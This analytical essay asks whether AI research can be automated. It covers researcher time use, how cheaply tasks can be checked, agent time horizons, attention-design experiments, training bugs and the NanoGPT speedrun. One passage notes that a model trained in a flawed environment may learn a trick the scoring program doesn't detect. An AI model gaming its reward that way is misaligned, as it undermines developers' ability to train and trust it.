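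*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from OpenAI. On 11 June 2026 the median employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because they run several agents at once. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June as in the previous November. Delegation has grown enormously, but these figures are weak evidence of how people spend their time, since an instruction that takes five minutes to write can start a three-hour run. Engineering operations made up a relatively large share of the agents' output for non-managers, including senior ones, while collaboration made up a larger share for managers and executives. That fits Owen's full report, although the figures cover the whole company.

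Another approach is to estimate hours from finished work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI applied a similar method to 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into its public Codex repository. Both estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which may be far from the time anyone spent on it. Merged changes also leave out abandoned attempts, which are common in research.

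### Counting the hours

Owen recommended using screen recordings to measure how researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as coding, designing experiments, monitoring runs, analysing results, reading papers and reviewing AI output. A company would then publish the mean and median share of time spent on each activity, tracked over time.

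METR labelled by hand the screen recordings of software developers working on 74 tasks for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, reviewing its output, waiting and sitting idle.

A questionnaire is a less expensive way to measure working hours. *Time Warp* (2025) asked developers how many hours they had spent on each activity in a list during the previous workweek. People probably remember one week better than a whole year, which is the period Anthropic asked its staff to recall. But the list was written for ordinary software work, so anyone studying AI researchers would have to add entries for training runs and for interpreting experiments.

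The share of time spent coding also depends heavily on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites one finding that developers spend more than 60% of their time coding, counting debugging and refactoring (tidying existing code). It also cites a study that observed 78 professionals over 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. The two findings are compatible, since people usually have to understand code to debug it.

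With researchers there is a further problem, because much of their thinking happens while they write code. Take an invented eight-hour day:

| What the researcher does | Hours | On the screen | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a variant of a model that the team has already specified | 2 | Code | Engineering |
| Fixes a crash in the program that loads data | 1 | Code | Engineering |
| Plots results and works out what they mean | 1.5 | Code | Research |
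| Tries small changes to decide which idea to pursue | 1.5 | Code | Research |
| Waits for a run to finish | 1 | Nothing | Waiting |
| Discusses what to test next | 1 | A meeting | Research |

Coding takes up 75% of this day if the time is classified by what is on the screen, but only 37.5% is engineering if it is classified by purpose, or 43% if the hour of waiting doesn't count as work. One of Owen's participants similarly said that when the work is new, writing the code and keeping track of every decision in it is part of doing good research. Interviews may also underestimate planning, as recordings do, because someone asked how long it takes may think only of the time set aside for it.

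A good count of working hours would record purpose as well as activity, perhaps by asking people at random moments what they are trying to find out. It would choose people at random within each role and level of seniority and follow them through a whole project, because a week spent watching a pretraining run involves very different work from a week spent planning one. Chan and colleagues warn that software will still miss thinking done away from the computer.

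It would also have to include the work that agents do. Suppose engineering used to fill 80 hours of a team's 100-hour week, and agents now do 60 of those. If the team works only the 40 hours that remain, engineering would be half of the human time. The drop from 80% would look like evidence against the premise, even though it happened because agents had taken over most of the engineering, as the argument predicts.

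### Hours and importance

The share of hours a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. One of Owen's participants called the choice of topic "such high leverage" because a dull or unimportant topic makes the rest of the project less valuable.

Some brief engineering tasks also have large consequences. During a manual restart, Meta's entire 992-GPU training run stopped while engineers looked for a faulty machine. Each hour of searching wasted 992 GPU-hours, however few people were involved.

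How much a team would lose if someone did a task badly is therefore a different question from how much it would gain if the task took no time. A team can lose a lot by choosing a topic badly but may gain little from choosing faster, because the choice is already quick. Routine debugging may be the opposite. Hours are relevant mainly to the gain, since they limit how much faster research can go when AI takes over a task. Even if Favaro and Clark are right to estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, a company could lose most of a year's progress by letting a poor judge do it.

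Hours saved can mislead in the same way. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, and asked how much more value they created with AI, because gains in speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. An interactive dashboard that AI builds in minutes might have taken days by hand, but it isn't worth days of work to a researcher who would otherwise have managed without one. Such work was common in Anthropic's survey, where staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped them with.

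## Which tasks can be checked quickly and cheaply

The argument holds only if engineering fills most of a researcher's week and most of that engineering divides into short, checkable tasks. Engineering that doesn't divide this way could be a poor fit for coding agents, even if it fills most of the week.

People usually call a task short if it takes little working time, but its feedback time can be much longer. Editing a configuration file takes minutes, while each of Hugging Face's standard trials took a day and a half. According to its own cost table, Hugging Face spent 15 days on pretraining trials for SmolLM3, using 192 GPUs, enough to run 24 standard trials at once. If each trial had depended on the previous result, only ten would have fitted into those 15 days. An agent that edited the file in a second instead of five minutes would barely change that number.

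### Greenblatt's classes of task

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt sorted tasks by who can check them, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and SWE stands for software engineering. From easiest to hardest for AI, the classes are:

- tasks that an agent can easily and cheaply check for itself
- tasks that a trainer or evaluator can readily check but the agent can't
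- tasks that are hard for anyone to check

Rewriting a program to run faster with the same output is among the easiest tasks to check, because the agent can run both versions and compare them. If a company asks a model to predict the result of an experiment that the company has already run, the company can check the answer at once, but the model can check it only by repeating the experiment. Nobody can quickly check a decision about which line of research to pursue next year.

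Greenblatt thinks that performance falls most when the agent can't check its own work, and that it matters less whether a trainer can check it. This is his impression, and he gives no measurements for it. If he is right, agents may do badly on tasks they can't check themselves, even when a company can score those tasks and train on them.

He also separates tasks by how much they depend on ideas that are not already on the internet. An agent can build software through many small improvements, but this works only when such improvements lead to a good solution. Software that depends on clever algorithms or on many machines working at the same time is harder to build this way. The programs that train frontier models run on many machines at once, so even some of the plain engineering in a frontier company may be harder for agents than the examples people usually give.

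### Why cheap checking helps twice

Checks that use little compute help a company train the model, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Scoring eight attempts at a task by running a project's tests takes very little compute. If each attempt instead required one of Hugging Face's standard trials, which takes about 290 GPU-hours, the eight attempts would use about 2,320 GPU-hours before the model learned anything from them. Greenblatt expects that companies generally won't be able to train agents on experiments that use as much compute as those the agents will later run, although skill at smaller experiments may carry over.

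The same checks help the finished agent while it works. The agent writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. If it misunderstands something or makes a bad decision, the next round of tests often exposes the mistake. This works only if the agent can write good enough tests, running them uses few resources, and the work can be improved piece by piece.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much checking helps. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The project then succeeds about 13% of the time. If tests expose nine in ten mistakes and the agent repairs them, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the project succeeds about 82% of the time. At any given success rate, the agent can handle projects about ten times as long. In this model, an agent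 that noticed and repaired every mistake could finish a project of any length. The numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes differ in how much damage they do. But the calculation shows how an agent that makes many mistakes can still finish a very long project, and why Greenblatt expects time horizons on such tasks to grow faster and faster.

An agent that has misread the goal may write tests that repeat the misreading, and its code will pass them. Greenblatt suggests having several agents write tests separately and improve them over time. This should catch careless errors but will help less with a misunderstanding that all the agents share.

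Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They chose priorities badly, tended to stop too early, and wrote low-quality code. They made much less progress on an AI research task that depended on finding good ideas.

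### A 20-fold gap in time horizons

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that this was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, which is consistent with his range. He thinks the horizon is much shorter at 90% reliability.

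Greenblatt thinks the horizon for tasks picked at random inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would make it four to six hours for the same model. The horizon on the easiest software projects would then be 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary work at an AI company. An agent's success in writing a whole compiler, one of the demonstrations he cites, is therefore a poor guide to how long a task a research team can give an agent.

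These numbers come from a few large projects, some of them Greenblatt's own and some unpublished at the time, so they are much less reliable than a benchmark result. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Greenblatt considered whether METR had used weak scaffolds and concluded that this explains only part of the gap. He attributes most of it to the difference between the tasks.

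A reader commented on the post that these projects go well largely because they are easy to divide. The reader proposed a different way to measure a horizon, which is to ask how long each person would need if an unlimited supply of people worked on the project in turn, each for a fixed time. To copy an existing program, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. A few days each might be enough, even if one person working alone would need a year. The reader also expected such a crowd to make mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to leave code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly how agents fail on these projects.

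Greenblatt largely accepted this. He said that his scaffold mostly divides tasks, and that by the reader's definition the horizon might well be a few days. He added that agents able to finish large projects in week-long pieces could still speed up research a good deal. That seems right, but it relies more heavily on the premise that engineering divides into short tasks. Some debugging divides well, since different agents can investigate different possible causes. It is harder to see how a series of agents, each new to the project, would decide whether six inconclusive experiments together justify changing course.

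### How much AI research falls in the easiest class

Greenblatt thinks that not much of the research AI companies now do falls wholly in the easiest class. Most of it requires either expensive evaluation or judgment in having the idea, setting up the experiment or interpreting the result. He sorts particular kinds of work like this:

| Kind of work | Cheap to check, with few new ideas? | Reason |
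|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment or model design | Yes | The agent can compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | The agent can test them directly |
| Improving prompts and scaffolds | Sometimes | It needs a good benchmark that is cheap to run |
| Running very small training experiments | Sometimes | The results are cheap, but their value may depend on good ideas |
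| Making AI products work better | Sometimes | It depends on the product |
| Optimizing a full-size training run | Often not | Testing is expensive, and some changes also affect what the model learns |
| Building tasks and environments for reinforcement learning | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, or how much harm a flawed one does |
| Collecting and processing data | Unclear | Greenblatt gives no specific reason |

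The two unclear rows matter a lot because companies need a very large number of training environments. An agent can easily confirm that an environment runs and that a correct solution earns a reward, but it is much harder to confirm that a model trained there will learn the intended skill and not a trick that the scoring program doesn't detect. Agents could produce most environments with little supervision if a company can tolerate many flawed ones, but somebody has to find the bad ones if a small share of them is enough to spoil the model.

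Data work probably also includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not. A search for benchmark questions copied into documents takes little time or compute to test on examples. But a team can learn only by training whether removing a category of documents improves the finished model.

This is the judgment of one researcher, Greenblatt, who says he isn't very confident in it. It also describes how companies do research now, and they may find ways to turn more of that research into tasks that can be checked cheaply. Still, it counts against the premise that most of the short tasks are checkable. Infrastructure and efficiency work come closest to fitting the premise, but he thinks even these usually fall partly outside the easiest class.

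### One change to attention, from code to full-size model

A single project can contain tasks from every class. Full attention compares each token in a text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. The Chinese company MiniMax has tried for several generations of models to replace it with something cheaper and, unusually, has written about its failures. Its experience, together with Hugging Face's, shows what it takes to check such a change:

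| Stage | Cost of one check | Feedback time | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the new code with existing code | One GPU, briefly | Seconds | The code is correct but the idea is bad |
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters | About 290 GPU-hours | A day and a half | Short texts hide damage that appears on long ones |
| Convert a large model and train it further | Roughly 50,000 GPU-hours | Days to weeks | A good design looks bad because the model has not adapted to it |
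| Train a large model from scratch | Hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours or more | Weeks to months | Benchmarks miss the weakness, or something else caused the result |

The figure of 50,000 is a rough estimate for a model the size of MiniMax's M2, which uses 9.8 billion of its parameters for each token, trained on another trillion tokens. It assumes that the compute needed is proportional to both the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, and that the GPUs work as efficiently as Hugging Face's did.

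**Code.** *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small added component scores the blocks, and the model attends only to the 16 it selects, so each token draws on at most 2,048 others, however long the text is. The team tested the code that picks the blocks against two existing routines. All three picked the same blocks, and on a text of 128,000 tokens the new code took 779 microseconds, compared with 3,970 for the standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. An agent could run this comparison by itself thousands of times a day. But the comparison shows only that the code finds the highest-scoring blocks quickly, and a model that ignores the other blocks might still be useless.

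A small training run is enough to test some changes to attention. A model has many attention heads, each of which normally keeps its own record of the text. Sharing records between heads saves memory. Hugging Face trained six small models, each with 32 heads, that differed in how many heads shared a record. Sharing between two, four or eight heads worked about as well as no sharing, but sharing between 16 or all 32 was clearly worse. Based on these results, the team used shared records in SmolLM3.

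The same trial would probably have given sparse attention a false pass. Hugging Face's small models read 4,096 tokens at a time, and its tests at that size left out RULER, a benchmark of how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. With MiniMax's settings, the last token of a 4,096-token text can still draw on half of it. At 64,000 tokens it can draw on about 3%. *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It reports RULER scores for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained once with full attention and once after conversion to MiniMax's method:

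| Length of text in tokens | Full attention | Converted to sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| 8,000 | 89.9 | 87.1 |
| 16,000 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| 32,000 | 80.0 | 57.7 |
| 64,000 | 72.0 | 44.7 |

Anyone who tested only at 4,000 tokens would have concluded that the cheaper method performed just as well. But the bad scores at 64,000 tokens may also be misleading, because the converted model had about 100 billion tokens of training to adapt, whereas MiniMax used 400 billion. Lai and colleagues also report that conversion loses almost nothing. Two competent teams reached opposite conclusions about much the same change, and settling the disagreement would take another expensive run.

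*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the most recent text. MiniMax added it to parts of an existing model and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, and both versions scored 99 on two RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens. But at 128,000 tokens, the score on one of those tasks fell from 90 to 72. After further training on examples of how to respond, the new version did better than full attention on some agent benchmarks and worse on others, so someone still had to decide which benchmarks mattered.

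A failure at this stage does not rule the design out. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that important attention patterns form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. A model that used the sliding window from the start might have developed different patterns. Sun adds that the same experiment could give opposite results on last month's data and this month's.

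Before M2, MiniMax had released a large model, MiniMax-Text-01, that mixed full attention with a kind that needs less compute. Small versions of it had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. The team found only at a larger scale that the model was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It then built a cheaper test for that weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, and the team went back to full attention for M2.

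Lai and colleagues, including Sun, later trained a model with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Their sparse attention method matched full attention on benchmarks, and MiniMax used it in its next model, M3. Even this comparison used only about a tenth of M2's training tokens. If agents had written all the code in this history, MiniMax would still have had to wait for the larger runs, from which it learned the most.

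Tests that use less compute, like the one MiniMax built, are also the main way a company could move research into the easiest class. Once such a test exists, an agent can use it to check its work for as long as anyone likes. Building a good one requires knowing what kind of damage to look for, and confirming that it works requires some of the large runs it was meant to replace.

### Faults that show at once and faults that stay hidden

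Debugging varies just as much. Anthropic describes a case that suits agents very well. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

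Anthropic chose the example and made the estimate itself, but Claude's success was probably not a fluke. Anthropic counts this among its most open-ended tasks, and Claude's success rate on such tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but each guess was easy to check because a job either crashed or kept running. Many jobs were failing, so Claude also had plenty of chances to try.

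Hugging Face ran into a fault that was equally easy to see but did not appear in small runs. Within hours of the start of SmolLM3's main run, the number of tokens processed per second dropped sharply. The team suspected the hardware and found that the storage system was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere during training. It copied the data onto each machine, but the drops continued. They also occurred on any single machine the team tried, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops shrank only when someone reduced the planned number of training steps from about 3 million to 32,000. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so short trials had barely triggered the problem.

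Once the team knew what to vary, it needed only one machine to check for the fault. Each test was quick, so an agent might have found the fault sooner by trying more possibilities. The replacement program then caused a different fault, in which one long, poor document could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. The team fixed that in about an hour by shuffling the data again.

The shared random seed in SmolLM3 was worse because the 3-billion-parameter trials had split the model across two GPUs in the same faulty way. When both versions in an ablation have the same fault, the difference between them can still look sensible. Hugging Face noticed the problem only by comparing SmolLM3 with its predecessor, trained without the split, and then found the cause within a day. By its own count, resetting the run and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours.

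The bug may also have spoiled other results. In trials with 1 billion parameters, two newer training algorithms reached a lower loss than the standard one, but they became unstable at 3 billion, so the team kept the standard algorithm. Hugging Face later suspected that the seed bug had caused the instability but did not confirm it. If the bug was the cause, a coding error led the team to a wrong conclusion about the algorithms, and no test of the algorithms themselves would have revealed the error.

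In a 2025 video discussion, OpenAI staff described a bug they encountered while training GPT-4.5. According to the quotations in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, the run crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps, which the team could easily have dismissed. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes generated automatically by Deciphr AI, quotes more of the discussion. The team had several open bugs with seemingly unrelated symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. The real cause, which got the fewest votes, was a fault in PyTorch's code for adding up numbers, in a part of the code that most users never reach. Correcting one line fixed all the open bugs. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes the effects as silent correctness failures, meaning that the program also produced wrong numbers without stopping.

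Fixes for rare faults take a long time to check, even after someone has found the faulty line of code. If a run crashes on average once every 1,000 steps, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a crash even if the fix does nothing. If each step took 20 seconds, engineers would have to wait almost 17 hours to be reasonably sure that the fix had worked. They also have to decide which oddities are worth investigating. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that something that looked really bad turned out to be fine probably about half the time.

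Reading code can catch faults that nobody has written a test for, which is how an OpenAI engineer found the GPT-4.5 summation bug. Agents can read code too. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automatic review by Claude of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. Such a review would not have caught the summation bug, because the faulty line was in PyTorch and not in a change that OpenAI had made to its own code.

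## How much of the progress comes from small steps

The argument also depends on the claim that small steps produce most of the improvement in frontier AI, which can't be established from working hours alone. Clark supports this claim by describing how the field works but gives no measurements. The existing measurements are mostly of training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

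### Steps, hours and improvement

The claim that AI research is mostly small steps can mean that most of the steps are small, that small steps take most of the hours, or that they bring most of the improvement. Suppose a team spends a year making training more efficient. It finds 20 changes that each improve efficiency by 2% and take 40 hours, and one change that doubles efficiency and takes 200 hours.

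| | Twenty gains of 2% | One doubling | Share from small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Hours | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Improvement | 1.49 times | 2 times | 36% |

Gains in efficiency multiply, so the 20 small gains of 2% come to 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, and the whole year's gain is about 2.97. The small steps' share, 36%, is the logarithm of 1.49 divided by the logarithm of 2.97. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares sum to 100%. Although 20 of the team's 21 steps were small, the one large step contributed more than the rest combined, and matching it would have taken 35 gains of 2%.

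Small gains could still outdo an occasional doubling if agents found hundreds of them a year, since a hundred gains of 2% multiply to a more than sevenfold improvement. That assumes that the supply holds out and that the gains multiply, which they often don't. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of well-known changes to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a small model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Some changes also interfere with each other. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that had accumulated many changes to a training method and then improved their result by removing some.

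### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best evidence for the premise is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Jordan set up in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They may change almost anything except the data, but they must repeat the run often enough to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. Since each record has to beat the last one and contestants share their code, the contest's history is a list of steps with a measured gain for each.

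The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), which is about 31 times as fast (METR, 2026). In June 2026, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026), about 35 times as fast as the starting time.

No single change among the first 21 records came close to doubling the speed. These are the five largest gains in that period:

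| Record | Change | Time before and after, in minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the network, made together | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 2 | A tuned learning rate and a newer way to encode the position of tokens | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for computing attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, with some tuning | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
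| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |

Together these five gave a 5.0x speedup, while the other 15 improvements in the same period gave a combined speedup of about 3.1x. After that the steps became much smaller. Between February 2025 and March 2026, contributors set 56 more records, which gained about 1.3% each on average and together roughly doubled the speed.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of part of that period, lists 16 changes and estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. One changed how many single numbers the model uses to weight its internal connections. Using 56 or 72 was noticeably faster than using 64, for reasons the contributor doesn't fully understand. The contributor had no job in AI and had studied language models in spare time for about six months. They advise aiming for many ideas rather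 than good ones, and testing any idea that is plausible. When a test takes a few minutes, testing seems able to substitute for much of research taste.

METR also sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow changes include upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, while moderate ones adapt a known technique with some expertise. Together they produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate changes account for 89% of the improvement. One researcher did the sorting with help from an AI model, so the exact split is a matter of judgment.

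But a shallow change can bring a large gain, as FlexAttention did. The contributor mostly had to move existing code to a tool just released by PyTorch's developers, who had done the hard part. Much of the speedrun's progress was like this. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries improved the record by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and invented ideas by only 1.6. The first 20 records included just one invention, Muon, whereas a third of the later ones were inventions. Contributors invented more as they caught up with published research, and the gains shrank over the same period. The speedrun is good evidence that small steps can turn known ideas into large improvements, but weaker evidence that small steps would be enough without new ideas from outside the contest.

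The public history measures the improvement from each successful step very well, but it also leaves out failed attempts and how many hours people worked.

It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. Muon does, since the developers of two much larger Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, adopted it. Jordan also tried the contest's code from October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. The resulting model matched a standard version on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. At the original size, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Cost and speed are different measures, but the results suggest that most but not all of the gain carried over to the larger model. Jordan expects certain tricks to fail in larger models.

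Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), notes that the 45-minute baseline reproduced GPT-2, a model from 2019, so contributors were partly catching up on years of research. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach also estimates that almost all of the gain came from needing fewer calculations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from doing the same calculations faster. Most of the useful steps were therefore experiments with the model and its training rather than code optimizations.

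The contest's result is probably not a fluke. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables, in which contributors cut the training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92.

### Why nobody can simply divide the credit

It is hard to say how much a single idea contributed, as the example of Muon shows. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and replacing the usual optimizer with it made training 1.26 times as fast. One later record refined Muon, and another spread its extra calculations across the eight GPUs. Together, these two fixes made training another 1.30 times as fast, a slightly larger gain than Muon's own, but they would have been useless without it. One could credit Muon with the full speedup of 1.63, or call it a medium-sized idea followed by two fixes that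 added more. Even the first 1.26 wasn't all due to the idea, because Jordan says that the standard way of doing Muon's central calculation would have made it too slow to be useful.

The difficulty is worse when every contribution is necessary. Suppose an idea makes training three times as efficient, but only after ten fixes, all of them necessary. Removing the idea or any one of the fixes would lose the whole gain. If credit means what would be lost without a contribution, each of the 11 contributions deserves 100% of the credit.

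The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit in such cases by averaging what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. Here each contribution gets one-eleventh of the credit, so the idea gets 9%. But if the team had submitted its ten fixes as a single change, the idea would get 50%, even though the research would be identical.

In cases like this, there is no single correct percentage of progress to credit to small steps. A forecaster would do better to ask what happens when one ingredient becomes plentiful. If agents supplied unlimited fixes and nobody had another large idea, progress would continue until further fixes to existing ideas brought little improvement. The forecaster would then need to estimate how far off that point is.

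### Changes whose benefit grows with scale

For language models from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues found almost the reverse of METR's proportions. They trained small transformers, some with parts typical of 2017 and some with modern parts, and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The modern parts gave roughly the same gain at every size. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with the size of the training run: about 8-fold near the small end of the experiments, 29-fold in larger ones and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at the computing budgets of 2023. The other large change, a corrected rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data, gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023 and is one of the breakthroughs on Aschenbrenner's list. All the other changes they counted gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold,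 and the two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The speedrun is consistent with this because it starts from a transformer and keeps its size roughly fixed, so neither of the two large changes could appear in it. Small steps can account for most of the progress within one design at one size even if they matter much less over a decade of growth.

The result also makes small-scale testing less useful for finding large ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the old and new rules for dividing computing power work about equally well at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and that the new one works better only in larger runs. An agent that tested both rules at that size would have had little reason to choose the new one.

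### How strong the objections are

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 compute budget, and that the pattern might change at larger scales. The total is certainly fragile, ranging from 485 to about 36,000 when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25%. The two large changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking of the changes is more believable than the figures.

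Ho's other objection is that the experiments leave out training data and post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of training data by combining model designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the newest data and design brought only about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two, so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han credit Greenblatt with observing that much of this data work looks like something automated researchers could do by training on several versions of a dataset and seeing which model is best.

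That supports the premise, but less than the 12-fold figure suggests. Patel and Han compared whole datasets, so nobody knows whether the gain came from hundreds of small filters or from a few ideas, such as training a program to predict which documents will help. They also used small models and suspect that large models benefit less from careful data selection.

Secrecy is another reason to doubt that Gundlach and colleagues found all the small gains. A 1% improvement is rarely enough for a paper, and a company that finds one has good reason to keep it quiet. An earlier statistical estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could account for. They suggest that a long tail of innovations they didn't test may explain part of the difference. Even if small steps explained the whole difference, the two large changes would still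 account for 72% of the larger total. Companies may also be keeping large ideas secret, and the 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain.

Clark and others reply that large ideas arrive years apart and small steps fill the time between them. The two large changes date from 2017 and 2022, so this is a fair point about forecasts for the next two or three years, a period that may not contain a large idea. But between those changes, companies also used far more computing power on each training run, which made their existing ideas more valuable. When Gundlach and colleagues compare successive models with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the efficiency gain stays at about 2-fold as computing budgets grow. On that account, much of what looked like a steady stream of improvements was growth in computing power.

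I find the best defence of the premise in what that growth required.

Larger training runs bring new problems, such as instability, running out of memory, and severe slowdowns. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it removed these obstacles and so let companies use more computing power. A fix that keeps a huge run from failing may show no gain in a small experiment that would have succeeded without it. Gundlach and colleagues accept that several changes with modest measured gains made training much more stable. The 352-fold gain therefore required both the transformer and years of small fixes that let people train very large ones, so the credit problem also applies to the industry as a whole.

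Other evidence suggests that large ideas account for a larger share of the progress. The factor of 2.6 for everything else includes an assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grew with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, were ones that work best at scale.

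On balance, the premise that most progress comes from small steps fits improvements to a known design well, but it is a poor account of the whole decade. It is most plausible for the periods between large ideas, provided that computing power keeps growing and that the fixes that make this growth possible count as small steps.

### What data would decide the matter

A frontier company could answer much of the question from its own records. It would need a list of every change it tried between two generations of a model, including the failures, with the hours each took, where the idea came from and the gain it brought. Such a list would give all three quantities for the same project, which no public source does.

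The company could then train four models: one with the old recipe, one that adds only the few large changes, one that adds only the small changes, and one that adds both. Suppose the large changes alone brought a 3-fold gain, the small ones alone 1.5-fold, and both together 4.5-fold. The gains would then multiply, and the large changes would deserve about 73% of the credit. If neither set did much alone but both together brought 4.5-fold, no division of credit would make sense. Some small changes would not run without the large ones, and the company should record that too.

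Such a study would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes to show whether a gain grows with scale. Outsiders could do a modest version. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older GPUs, which leaves plenty of room for larger experiments.

Post-training needs its own comparison. Patel and Han think many of the past two years' gains came from reinforcement learning, and Ho notes that companies publish too little about the computing power they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a trend. The comparison would have to test the four models on the kinds of tasks people give to agents, because loss on web text would be the wrong measure for post-training.

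A company could also test how much progress small steps can produce. It could fix the main design and the computing budget for one generation, let people and agents make as many small improvements as they can, and track how fast the gains shrink. In the speedrun, the average gain per record fell from about 15% for the first 20 records to 1.3% for the next 56.

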